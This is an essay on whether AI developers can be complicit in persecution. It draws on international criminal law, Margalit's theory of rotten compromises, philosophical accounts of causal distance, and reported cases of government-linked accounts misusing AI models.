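# Causal Distance and Knowledge in Judging Whether AI Developers Are Complicit in Persecution

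## What does it mean to call an AI developer complicit?

Complicity is blameworthy contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. A getaway driver doesn't rob the bank himself, but people hold him accountable for his part if he knew about the robbery. A company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) model and supplies it to others can face the same charge. Most customers will use the model for tasks like writing code or translating letters, but a few may use it to persecute a minority. The developer doesn't persecute anyone itself, so the dispute is about how much it helped, what it knew, and whether it could have stopped helping.

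The principal is the person or body that commits the wrong, which here means the persecutor. A contributor is anyone whose act helps the principal, whether or not the contributor deserves blame for it. A utility that supplies electricity to a secret police headquarters is a contributor, and so is a firm that cleans the building's windows. Calling either of them complicit adds the judgment that it deserves blame, and that judgment needs an argument.

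That argument concerns the responsibility of the developer, not the AI system. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, reports that the dominant view in international law rejects criminal responsibility for AI itself. Criminal law presumes an offender who has awareness and intent and can be affected by punishment, so most scholars leave accountability with the people who develop, deploy or operate the system.

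### What counts as persecution

Persecution has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday speech. Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, defines it as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights", contrary to international law, because of a group's identity (International Criminal Court, 2021). The ground may be political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious or gender-based, or it may be another that international law universally treats as impermissible.

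UN Women's *Brief Comments on the development of a policy* (2022) recounts how a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its *Krnojelac* judgment, considered how severe an act must be to count as persecution. The judges found that no "comprehensive list" of persecutory acts exists. Acts already listed in the tribunal's statute as crimes against humanity were grave enough by definition, provided the perpetrator had discriminatory intent. Any other act had to match them in gravity, as a "gross or blatant" denial of fundamental human rights. By that measure, a government that jails worshippers for their faith has committed persecution, but a city that refuses a permit for one religious procession probably has not.

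A prosecutor before the Court has to prove more than the definition requires. Persecution is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that a state or organisation carries out as a matter of policy, and the perpetrator must know of the attack. It must also be connected to another crime within the Court's jurisdiction, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment. These conditions determine which cases an international court may try, but the shorter definition is enough for a moral judgement.

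The Court also tries only individuals, so a charge of complicity there would name an executive or an engineer rather than the firm. National courts can hear civil claims against the firm, as the US Supreme Court did in 2023 with a claim that Twitter had aided terrorism.

### The two halves of accomplice liability

Aiding and abetting is the legal form of complicity, which makes a person liable for helping someone else commit a crime or civil wrong. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, starts from the rule that criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. An accomplice's wrongful act is helping the principal commit the crime, and the state of mind concerns what the accomplice knew or wanted when giving that help.

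The act can take many forms. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" and expressly includes providing the means for a crime. Coco explains that the international tribunals that preceded the International Criminal Court asked whether the help made a substantial contribution to the crime or had a substantial effect on it. They did not require a plan or an agreement between helper and principal. The helper also did not have to be near the crime in place or time, so Coco concludes that the developer of a weapon system could bear responsibility for its unlawful use even if far removed from its deployment. There does have to be a crime. If a ministry orders a surveillance system but never tries to harm anyone with it, the supplier is not an accomplice, even if it hoped or feared that the ministry would.

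State of mind is harder to judge, because legal systems disagree about whether an accomplice must want to assist the crime or only know that their act will assist it. In one of Coco's hypothetical cases, an intelligence officer oversees the development of an AI system that flags people by ethnic and religious profile. The officer sees the potential for misuse but justifies the system on grounds of national security. The government later uses the flags to round up members of the group and detain them arbitrarily. On Coco's analysis, the officer clearly helped, and the crime could amount to persecution. Whether the officer is an accomplice depends only on state of mind, since the officer knew of the danger but did not necessarily intend the crime or mean to assist it.

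### How a model reaches its users

A general-purpose AI model has many more uses than a locksmith's tools. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different systems and applications. Its developer did not choose those tasks one by one. The same model can draft a school timetable or a detention schedule, so the fact that a developer supplied it is little evidence of what the developer was helping with.

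How a developer supplies a model is more informative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act mentions programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways of bringing a model to market. Each route matters to complicity according to how much of the model's use the developer can see and whether the developer can stop it.

**Public accounts.** Anyone with an email address can usually open a public account. The model runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor conversations and close accounts, but it has much more difficulty finding out who is typing and what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably with ties to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would have compared transport bookings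 with police records to give early warning of travel by people whom the authorities classed as high-risk and connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. OpenAI banned the user but could not confirm what technology the user meant to build on, or whether any government body had ever used such a tool. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) reports that the company recognised the vocabulary of China's public security system in prompts from a group of accounts but could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

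A programming interface lets another company's software send requests to the model and pass the answers on to its own customers. Just Security calls such a company an "integrator", for example a bank whose customer-service chatbot runs on someone else's model. The integrator can monitor its own users. The developer can cut off the integrator and all of its users, but the requests it receives may not identify who typed them.

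**Government contracts.** Here the developer knows who the customer is. How much it can see of the customer's use depends on the contract terms and the engineering, and two American companies described very different arrangements in 2026. Neither account concerned persecution. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon gets access only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safeguards, including automated classifiers that check whether anyone crosses its stated limits. The company also says that engineers and safety researchers with security clearance stay involved, and that it can terminate the contract if the government violates it. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

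The *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), issued by a federal judge in California, treats it as undisputed that the company has no backdoor access to its technology after deployment in a national security system. But a developer without such access still has influence, because it decides how to build the model. The Pentagon still worried about this influence, and in September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate its model's design to keep it from performing national-security tasks.

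**Custom models.** A developer, or a customer with the right access, can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on chosen examples until it does one job well. When the developer's own engineers do this, they normally have to learn what the job is, because they need examples of right and wrong answers. The regulatory threshold for such changes offers little guidance on complicity, because it measures the size of a change, and a small change can serve a very specific purpose. The Commission treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

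Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training and needs in order to work, can run it on private machines, where the developer can't see or stop its use. A developer has more control over hosted accounts, as one surveillance project shows. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for tools that monitored social media and ran on other companies' models. OpenAI saw this and banned the accounts. Its report also named a version of Llama, whose weights Meta gives away, among the AI tools behind the operators' code, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*. Meta did not confirm that its model was involved. If the operators used a downloaded copy, Meta would have had no account to inspect or close.

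### Liability, blame and the decision to supply

People who call an AI developer complicit may mean that a court could hold the company or its staff liable under a particular law. They may mean that the company deserves moral blame, which it can deserve even if no court has jurisdiction or enough evidence. Or they may be arguing about a future decision, whether the company should supply the customer at all. One worry about that decision is that a deal might be what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a rotten compromise, an agreement that establishes or maintains a regime of cruelty and humiliation.

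These can differ, as the prosecution of the delivery company FedEx shows. In 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted FedEx for shipping controlled drugs for online pharmacies that allegedly sold them to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. Prosecutors alleged that drug regulators and Congress had warned the company several times, and that it kept shipping even after it learned of arrests and convictions among the pharmacies' owners. Four days into the trial, they dropped the case without explanation. Just Security notes that the judge had just asked to hear from two federal drug agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. FedEx was therefore not held legally liable, though its competitor UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million. If the allegations were true, a critic could still blame FedEx for carrying parcels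 that it had strong reason to think unlawful. And a manager deciding whether to keep those pharmacies as customers did not need to settle either legal liability or blame, because serious doubt about their business was reason enough to drop them.

A developer can also refuse sales that it believes a court would allow. Anthropic refused to let the US military deploy its technology for "any lawful use", according to a government court filing described in The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*.

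### The ministry and its supplier

To compare kinds of help, it is useful to hold the wrong itself constant. Imagine an interior ministry that persecutes a religious minority. On government orders it cancels the identity papers of people who belong to the sect, shuts them out of schools and paid work, and detains many of them without trial. It does so because of their faith, so there is no doubt that this is persecution in the sense of Article 7. The ministry is the principal. A foreign company has developed a general-purpose model, and the ministry's staff use it in their work against the sect. The company is a contributor. Its part comes in four variants:

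- **Variant A.** Ministry staff open ordinary public accounts, on the same terms as anyone else. They use the model to draft orders, translate seized letters and summarise informers' reports. The developer does not notice.
- **Variant B.** The staff use the same accounts for the same work, but the developer discovers what they are doing. It keeps serving the accounts.
- **Variant C.** The developer signs a continuing contract with the ministry and provides technical support. It knows of the persecution when it signs.
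- **Variant D.** The developer has the contract and the knowledge of variant C. Its engineers also train a version of the model that sorts citizens by sect.

The ministry's clerks can type the same prompts and get the same answers in A and B, with only the developer's knowledge differing. OpenAI's Uyghur case began like A, but the company banned the user upon discovery. In C, the developer deals with the ministry by name and takes on duties towards it. In D, the developer makes something for the ministry that its other customers do not get, and the engineers who train it have to know who belongs to the sect to recognise a correct answer.

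## When is an accommodation with a persecutor rotten?

In variants C and D the developer signs a contract with the ministry. Signing it may be wrong, whatever the ministry's staff later do with the model, because the contract may be a rotten compromise. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) defends compromise in general, especially for the sake of peace, even when it means giving up some justice. He rules out only rotten compromises, which he thinks nobody should accept under any circumstances.

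### What makes a compromise rotten

The book grew out of two lectures, *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), in which Margalit uses a story from Genesis to separate two senses of the word "compromise". Abraham needs a burial place for his wife, and Ephron owns one. Suppose the plot is worth 450 shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. Any price in between leaves both better off. Any such price, including the 400 shekels they settled on, is a compromise in a thin sense that Margalit calls "anemic".

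He is interested in a fuller sense of compromise, which he calls "sanguine". Two sides are deadlocked, and each believes that with enough stamina it could get everything it wants. They break the deadlock by each giving something up, and neither forces the other. In the clearest cases they also recognise each other's point of view as legitimate. An agreement needs enough of these features, but not all of them, to be a sanguine compromise.

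Such a compromise is rotten because it helps sustain a regime of cruelty and humiliation, which Margalit calls an inhuman regime. He defines humiliation as treating human beings as if they were not human, and cruelty as a pattern of deliberately causing pain and distress. In the lectures he adds that both must be systematic and permanent features of the political order. The legal definition of persecution concerns what someone does to a group rather than the character of a whole political order. A brief or local persecution might not make a regime inhuman, so a supplier could be complicit in persecution without having made a rotten compromise. The imagined ministry probably does meet Margalit's test, because its treatment of the sect is both severe and government policy. The ministry leaves everyone else alone, but that is no defence, since American slavery also targeted only one part of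 the population.

Margalit forbids helping such a regime because he thinks morality is about how people should treat each other simply because they are human. A regime that treats some people as less than human rejects the premise on which every other moral claim depends, so he won't let anyone weigh that wrong against ordinary gains. In the introduction to the book's German edition, *Über Kompromisse und faule Kompromisse* (2011), he contrasts rotten compromises with deals that are merely shady, bad or shabby. A shabby deal exploits the other side's weakness but may still be justified if the alternatives are worse, whereas a rotten compromise is never justified and can at best be excused.

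### How Margalit judges his cases

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Hitler could take the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia with a German population, in return for a promise to demand no more territory. Margalit argues that the agreement was rotten because it was made with Hitler, whose regime rejected the idea of a shared humanity altogether, which Margalit calls radical evil. If Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of the Weimar Republic, had made the same demand in the name of the Sudeten Germans' right to govern themselves, Margalit thinks granting it might have been unwise but would not have been rotten. He doesn't fault the motive of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who sincerely wanted peace. But he considers Chamberlain's failure to recognize the regime's radical evil a moral failure as well as a political mistake.

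Margalit objects to the content of the US Constitution rather than to its signers, whom he thinks highly of. It allowed the importation of slaves until 1808 and required states to return escaped slaves. In the lectures he concludes that the agreement probably did not help to maintain slavery, because the union undermined slavery more than it sustained it. But he thinks the moral verdict depends on what the framers could judge in good faith at the time. Even an honest belief that union would hasten abolition would not have been enough if abolition was too far off. He sets the limit at one generation, because he rejects any plan that sacrifices people now alive for their descendants. The 1808 clause came close to that limit and covered only imports, so it offered nothing to people already enslaved.

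He was firmer by the time the book came out. In a 2009 talk, also called *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, he said slavery was a cockroach in the soup rather than a fly in the ointment, which spoils an agreement without destroying it. In *Compromise and Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Sanford Levinson also classes the Constitution's protection of slavery as a rotten compromise.

Margalit reaches opposite verdicts on two agreements with Stalin. According to John Gray's review in The New York Review of Books, he thinks Churchill was right to ally Britain with the Soviet Union in 1941. Stalin had by then killed far more people than Hitler, but Margalit considers Hitler's evil an attack on morality itself. He condemns the Yalta agreement of 1945, which accepted Stalin's cruel and humiliating rule over Eastern Europe. The agreement also made possible the forced return of more than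 two million people to the Soviet Union. Most were captured soldiers, and some had never been Soviet citizens.

Margalit's closest case to commerce is the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, who enslaved its people and, by Margalit's figures, caused eight to ten million deaths. In 1884 and 1885, Leopold gave France and the United States trading advantages in return for recognising his rule. Margalit calls these treaties thoroughly rotten. He considers the objection that they were private deals rather than political compromises, because Leopold held the Congo as private property, and replies that this is true only in a legal sense.

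### What "maintain" and "agree" require

Maintaining a regime means having some effect on it, so Margalit's definition already depends on causation. The slavery case suggests that the relevant effect is the one the parties could reasonably expect when they signed. On that reading, if a government buys a model to forecast the weather for farmers, and nobody could reasonably expect the sale to help its persecution, the sale does not maintain the persecution.

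Yalta complicates this, because Soviet troops already occupied Poland when the Allies signed. As Gray points out in his review, the Allies could have done nothing to change that. Margalit condemned the agreement anyway, partly because it made Soviet rule look legitimate. David McCabe, reviewing the book in Commonweal, sees a difficulty. Margalit admits that merely negotiating with a regime can give it legitimacy. If legitimacy helps to maintain a regime, every agreement with an inhuman regime is rotten, including the wartime alliance with Stalin.

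A reasonable answer is to ask how much the legitimacy is worth to the regime. Leopold gave up trading advantages to get recognition from two powerful states. A ministry gains much less standing from an account with a software company, so the case against an AI developer will usually have to rest on the practical help its model gives.

Agreement requires some awareness of what one is agreeing to. In variant A the developer does not know that the ministry is using its accounts against the sect, so it has not agreed to that use. But ignorance is not always an excuse for Margalit, who thinks it should have been clear by the 1930s what Nazism stood for. Evidence of awareness can also be indirect. In *Cockroaches and Compromise*, Paul Starr notes that the Allies called the forced returns to the Soviet Union "Operation Keelhaul", after a naval punishment that few sailors survived. He takes the name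 as a strong sign that British and American officials knew what would happen to the people they sent back.

In variant B, the developer finds out about the persecution and keeps serving the accounts. Margalit's warning against agreeing "even passively" fits this case awkwardly, because the ministry may not know that anyone has noticed. The developer has tolerated the persecution and may deserve blame for that, but it has not reached an understanding with anyone.

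### When a supplier makes an accommodation

Most sales are not compromises in Margalit's sense. As he told his audience, someone who agrees on a price for a pair of shoes has not compromised with the seller. People don't talk that way even in a souk, where they bargain. An ordinary subscription to an AI model is even less of a compromise, because the company publishes its price and terms, a clerk accepts them, and neither side concedes anything. Supplying a persecutor in this way can still be wrong, but for some reason other than the ban on rotten compromises.

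It is also unclear whether a company can make a rotten compromise. Laure Gillot-Assayag stresses in *Margalit & Limits to Political Compromise* that Margalit wrote about relations between states and did not extend his rule to ordinary individual morality. A company that supplies a government is neither a state nor a private individual, so applying the rule to it goes beyond what Margalit set out to do. His discussion of the Congo treaties gives some support for extending the rule, since he treated them as political despite Leopold's private ownership.

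If the rule extends to companies, a supplier makes an accommodation when it gives up a limit it would otherwise have kept and gets something in return, as part of an understanding with a customer. The accommodation is rotten if giving up that limit can be expected to help sustain an inhuman regime, and the supplier knows this or plainly should.

**Relaxing a use policy for one customer.** Suppose the developer forbids everyone to use its model to sort people by religion. The ministry wants the model to do this and to recommend whom to detain. After talks stall, the developer lifts its ban on sorting for this customer, and the ministry drops its demand for recommendations. This is a compromise in the full sense, because both sides have made concessions and the developer has accepted as legitimate a purpose that its own rules exclude. It is rotten because sorting citizens by religion helps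 the ministry find its victims. An exception that let state hospitals use the model for medical advice might be just as much of a compromise without being rotten.

Staying silent to keep a market is harder to classify. If the developer says nothing only out of caution, there is no agreement. But suppose officials hint that companies which criticise the treatment of the sect will lose their licences, and the developer stays silent to keep its licence. Each side now gets something from the other, even though nobody has signed anything. The developer might reply that the officials coerced it. By Margalit's rough test, a threat is coercive if it leaves someone with only options that are noticeably worse than before, and a developer that could once both criticise and trade must now give up one of them. But he also treats coercion as a matter of degree, and a company that can survive on its other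 markets is under far less pressure than a country facing invasion.

A more serious weakness in the charge is that silence rarely keeps a persecution going. The silence would matter much more if the developer alone had seen the detention orders and could have warned people.

**Accepting any use the customer's own law permits.** This term doesn't restrain a government that can make persecution legal, and the ministry is already acting on government orders. If the developer offers the same term to every customer, accepting it resembles buying shoes. If the developer first insisted on its own limits and gave them up to win the contract, it has conceded its own judgement about acceptable use. Disputes over "any lawful use" terms, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, are largely about who should make that judgement.

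An agreement can be rotten even if the contract does not mention the sect. James Madison kept the word "slave" out of the Constitution, but Margalit still holds that the document recognised slavery. When the developer signs matters more than how the contract is worded. A developer that signs with a decent government has not agreed to a persecution that begins two years later, if it had no reason to expect one. If it renews the contract after the arrests have started, it is making a new agreement, knowing more than it did when it first signed.

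### Is the ban too strict, too vague or harmful?

Margalit does not hold to the ban quite as strictly as he words it. In the book's introduction, he asks readers to take "come what may" very literally, but in the earlier lectures he called the phrase an overstatement and allowed a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. McCabe argues that the alliance with Stalin commits Margalit to a weaker rule anyway, something like "make no agreements with inhuman regimes unless doing so helps to fight worse ones". The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whose criticism Starr reports, generally favour any compromise that improves on the status quo and find the one-generation limit arbitrary. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin also hold that complicity can sometimes be justified.

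Starr grants that the limit is somewhat arbitrary but defends the taboo for its effect on people who make decisions. A leader who takes Margalit seriously should tremble before signing, and a rule of steady improvement won't produce that reaction. This is a good reason to teach the rule in its strict form, but it doesn't show that the rule has no exceptions, and McCabe is right on that point. The exception offers little to a company, though, because only a reduction in cruelty and humiliation can count in favour of a rotten deal, not revenue or market share.

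The vagueness of "inhuman" is a bigger problem for a supplier. Gillot-Assayag worries that humiliation depends on who feels humiliated, and observes that some white Southerners felt humiliated by desegregation. Margalit can answer this, because he defines humiliation by how a regime treats people, not by how they feel, and he also requires cruelty. His answer is less convincing for the comparison between tyrants. Gray argues that communism was radically evil too, because Lenin, who called for cleansing Russia of "vermin" such as the rich, also put whole groups outside morality. A supplier need not settle that dispute, since Margalit and Gray both regard Stalin's regime as cruel and humiliating.

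A supplier needs a way to judge a regime while the facts are still coming in. Hoover (2010), in *On compromise and rotten compromise*, objects that Margalit relies on historical cases whose verdicts are already settled, which hides how hard it is to tell in the present whether a deal will maintain an inhuman regime. Iran illustrates this difficulty. In 2009 Margalit said that Iran was not an inhuman regime in his vocabulary but might be turning into one. Carnegie Council's *Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2015) still judged Iran oppressive but not radically evil by his standard. Margalit replies that he offers a moral vocabulary and may have his facts wrong. That is a fair reply for a philosopher, but a company deciding whether to sign a deal also needs the facts. The legal definition of persecution gives the company a somewhat firmer basis for its decision, because the company can ask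 whether a government is severely depriving a particular group of its rights without first judging the whole regime.

Some people would argue that refusing to deal with a persecutor abandons its victims, and that a developer loses any chance to insist on limits if it leaves. Margalit has some sympathy for engagement. He said in his talk that recognising an enemy as a negotiating partner can humanise the enemy, and he once travelled to Gaza with a friend from the Israeli movement Peace Now to meet Hamas leaders. His ban allows talking to an inhuman regime and setting conditions. A Carnegie Council article on North Korea under Kim Jong-il recommended pursuing security talks without waiting for progress on human rights, but making trade agreements depend on it.

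Margalit is much less willing to accept protection as an excuse for the deal itself. The British foreign minister Anthony Eden defended the forced returns to the Soviet Union as necessary to get Allied prisoners home safely and keep good relations with Stalin. Margalit, as Gray's review quotes him, found "not a shred of evidence" that refusing would have ended the alliance, or that the Soviets had threatened reprisals against the prisoners. A developer that says its contract protects the sect should also have to give evidence. It would have to point to people whom the ministry will release or leave alone because of the contract, and those who benefit would have to include the believers now in detention.

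## What does causal distance measure?

Margalit's ban concerns agreements, and most of a developer's customers never negotiate one. When someone uses an ordinary account to persecute people, the developer can most naturally argue that it was too far from the wrong to deserve blame. Lawyers and philosophers often accept some version of this defence, but they mean different things by "far", and a supplier can be far from a wrong in one sense and very near it in another.

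### Four kinds of distance

The simplest way to measure causal distance is to count the steps between a contribution and the harm. American tort law once did this almost literally with its "first house rule", which the philosopher of law Michael Moore describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. A railway whose sparks burned down a town had to pay only for the houses that the sparks ignited directly, not for those that caught fire from their neighbours. Nobody made a decision between the first house and the last, and the fire might have crossed the town in an afternoon, so the last house was far from the railway only in the number of steps. The official reason for the rule was to protect a young industry from ruin, so it is weak evidence that steps matter in themselves.

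Causal distance can also be measured by the number of free choices other people make between an act and the harm. Suppose a man sets a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that it will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger walks past and relights it to enjoy the explosion, and the bomb kills the guard as the bomber expected. The stranger added only one step, but because that step was a free choice to set off the bomb, Moore reports that standard legal doctrine does not treat the bomber as the cause of the death.

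An act can be far in time and place from the harm it causes, even when there are few steps and no new choices between them. In the old American case *People v. Botkin*, poisoned candy travelled a long way from California to its victim, and nobody who carried the parcel chose to poison anyone. Similarly, a buried bomb can injure someone years later without anyone making a new choice.

A contribution can also be near in all these ways and still supply only a small share of the effect. Suppose two attackers stab a man at the same moment and he bleeds to death from both wounds, though only one would have killed him by itself. The attacker who made the smaller wound is as close to the death as the other attacker, but most of the blood came from the larger wound.

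In variant A of the ministry example, these measures give different results. An official's free decision to sign a detention order comes between the model's draft and the arrest, but the draft may be only two or three steps from the arrest and a few minutes older than the signature. The draft's share of the effect could be small if the ministry relied mostly on informers and police to find its victims.

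The measures diverge further with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of protected material without permission. Mukherjee and Chang worry that such autonomy shields the user and the developer because it obscures the link between a general instruction and a particular wrong. But the autonomy adds only causal steps, not a free choice by another person, so the humans have nobody else to blame. Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping these cases as a causal graph and using it to divide fault among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. The graph could record every kind of distance, but a court would still have to decide which kinds reduce blame.

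### What another person's free choice changes

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré put most weight on free choices. In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, they tried to describe how ordinary people pick out "the cause" of an event from all the conditions it needed. They thought people pick abnormal events and deliberate human acts, and that a later deliberate act can displace an earlier one as the cause. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, quotes their principle that a "free deliberate and informed" act, intended to exploit a situation, breaks the causal connection with whoever created the situation.

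In Hart and Honoré's example of a forest fire, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to go out, B deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that B caused the fire. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire back to A.

Honoré later argued in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) for drawing the line there because people need to regard some achievements and failures as their own. Without a limit on attribution, a student's exam result would belong equally to the parent, the teacher and the doctor who made it possible. By the same reasoning, the detentions belong to the ministry, because its officials know what they are doing, nobody coerces them, and the developer did not give them their motive.

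Critics object that the principle is too vague for hard cases, such as a road accident followed by bad hospital treatment. The principle has a more serious gap when applied to suppliers. It identifies who caused a harm, but someone who did not cause it in this sense may still have helped another person to do it. In Hart and Honoré's fire example, neither person helps the other, because A and B are not working together. If B had asked A for the petrol and explained what it was for, few people would think that B's free choice settled whether A was to blame.

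Kadish, an American scholar of criminal law, used this gap to explain why the law has a doctrine of complicity. His influential 1985 article, *Complicity, Cause and Blame*, assumes that a principal acts from free will. An accomplice therefore does not cause the crime in the ordinary way, and the law needs a separate basis for holding helpers liable. Kadish requires only that the help could have contributed to the principal's act, even if there is no reason to think it made a difference in the particular case.

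That condition is very easy to meet. Electricity could contribute to almost anything a secret police force does, and so could a general-purpose model. Kadish's account therefore has to rely almost entirely on the helper's state of mind to separate accomplices from other helpers, and in a later article he asked whether reckless help could ever be enough for criminal liability. The assumption about free will is doubtful too. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, considers someone who hires a hitman. The hitman could change his mind after getting the go-ahead, but Gardner thinks this is causally no different from the wind changing after someone throws a ball, and that the person who hired the hitman has straightforwardly caused him to kill.

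### Must an accomplice make a difference?

Gardner himself holds that both principals and accomplices make a difference, and that accomplices make theirs through principals. He relies on a distinction between killing and causing death. To kill is to cause a death other than by contributing to someone else's killing. So a client who hires a hitman causes a death, but only the hitman is a killer. Similarly, one person can bring about another's torture without being the torturer.

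This seems a better account of the intervening choice than one in which that choice breaks the causal chain. The ministry is the persecutor because it decided freely, but the developer still has to answer for its own contribution.

Gardner also explains why remote helpers usually deserve less blame. He thinks that preventing wrongdoing is everyone's business, whoever the wrongdoer is. But people are generally better placed to prevent their own wrongs than another person's, which depends on things like where that person is and how much they themselves know about what is going on. Watching everyone else's conduct as closely as one's own would waste attention. On this explanation, distance matters only because distant people tend to be ignorant or powerless, so it should matter much less when a distant supplier is neither.

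His account is weakest when the help was unnecessary. Suppose a woman lends tools to a burglar who would have got into the house without them. Gardner insists that she made a difference even so: she added a burglary that she assisted and subtracted one that she did not. She can't treat the two as cancelling out, he argues, unless she lent the tools in order to avoid the other burglary. (Suppliers who say that a competitor would have stepped in raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

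Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that this sort of arithmetic covers too many cases. Someone who gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one also replaces one murder with another, but the shirt has no bearing on the killing. Gardner could answer that a shirt isn't assistance, since he requires help that really helps. But then he needs a way to tell when unneeded help has really helped, and adding and subtracting burglaries doesn't provide one.

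Kutz concludes that an accomplice need not cause anything. It is enough that the help might have made a difference, as when someone hands a killer a spare rifle in case the first one jams. His main legal example is an Alabama case from the 1890s. Judge Tally knew that his brothers-in-law meant to kill a man called Ross, and he sent a telegram telling the operator not to deliver a warning. The court said it was enough that such help deprived the victim of "a single chance of life", even if nobody could show that the victim would have used that chance. Kutz agrees that Tally contributed to the death but denies that this is causation if Ross would probably have died anyway. Kutz also had in mind the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending brutal interrogations after 2001. Many of the abuses would probably have happened without the lawyers' approval, and some may have happened before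 they wrote anything.

The Alabama court's test applies well to the ministry's case. A model that helps officials get through their lists a day sooner may deprive some believers of their chance to flee, including some whom the police would probably have caught eventually. This is a real contribution even without proof that a particular detention depended on the model.

Kutz drops causation altogether and says that what unites all cases of complicity is the accomplice's attitude towards both the help and the crime. This fits a volunteer lookout, but it is much less informative about a company whose only aim is to sell subscriptions. One of his cases also supports him less than it first appears to. A New Zealander named Larkin said he had overheard some men planning to rob a liquor store and had gone to stand watch outside without telling them. An appeal court accepted that he arrived after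 the burglary was over, and convicted him as an accessory after the fact instead. Larkin's conviction therefore doesn't establish that help which nobody noticed or needed makes someone an accomplice.

The two positions lead to the same judgment about most uses of a model. If ministry staff ask for a translation and work from it, the model has actually helped them. The positions would differ on an account that the ministry opened as a backup and never used. Gardner would find no complicity in supplying it, because a failed attempt to help is only an attempt, but Kutz could find some if the supplier had the required state of mind.

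### Does causation come in amounts?

Moore instead treats causation as a matter of degree, with a cause contributing less to an outcome the more events lie between them. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for someone to be reading Moore's essay today, but too many events have intervened for Caesar to be responsible for that. Moore suggests that distance in time and space matters only as a rough guide to the number of intervening events. This explains the case of the buried bomb, because very little happens to the bomb over the years.

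In *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, Moore also uses the theory to divide accomplices into kinds. He separates helpers who truly cause the harm from those whose help was necessary to it and those who only raised its chances. He adds people who are liable because of a culpable state of mind or their relationship to the wrongdoer. He doubts that the law needs accomplice liability as a separate category. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, objects that accomplices contribute through their principals in more varied ways than Moore's account allows.

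The main problem with degrees of causation is that they have no unit. Beebee (2013) explains in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* that Moore thinks the law should refer to a real and objective relation when it uses causal concepts to decide liability. If two wounds contribute to a death, we can at least compare the blood loss from each. But suppose an official at a ministry decides whom to detain and a model then writes nearly every word of the order. The model did almost all the work if we count words, perhaps half if we count hours, and none if we count decisions about people's lives. A developer would naturally choose the last measure and a critic the first. Moore admits that any exact line on such a continuum would be arbitrary, and proposes a deliberately vague one that leaves out trivial contributions. That line can excuse the firm that washes the ministry's windows, but it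 is unlikely to settle an argument about the firm that supplies its drafting software.

### How people judge distant causes

Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of ordinary speech, so critics could complain that they had only described how lawyers talk. Psychologists have since tested some of their claims. In *Intervening causation and the mitigation of responsibility for harm*, Fincham and Shultz (1981) gave people stories in which something happened between one person's act and a harm. People held the first person less responsible when the intervening event was someone else's voluntary act.

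Summers describes a later study of the forest fire by McClure and colleagues, who varied whether a person or lightning started the fire and whether a person or the wind then fanned it. Whether the person started the fire or fanned it, participants rated the person as a more important cause than the natural event. Other researchers found the same preference in stories about an icy road and an overdose, even when the human act and the natural event were equally likely to produce the harm. Probability alone apparently doesn't explain the extra weight people give to deliberate acts.

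The number of steps seems to work differently. Engelmann and Waldmann (2022), in *How causal structure, causal strength, and foreseeability affect moral judgments*, compared short chains of events with longer ones in three studies of accidental harm with more than 2,000 participants. Participants judged the act and the person more leniently when the chain was longer, but they also thought the harm was less likely, and so harder to foresee. When the researchers made the harm equally likely and foreseeable in both chains, length had little effect.

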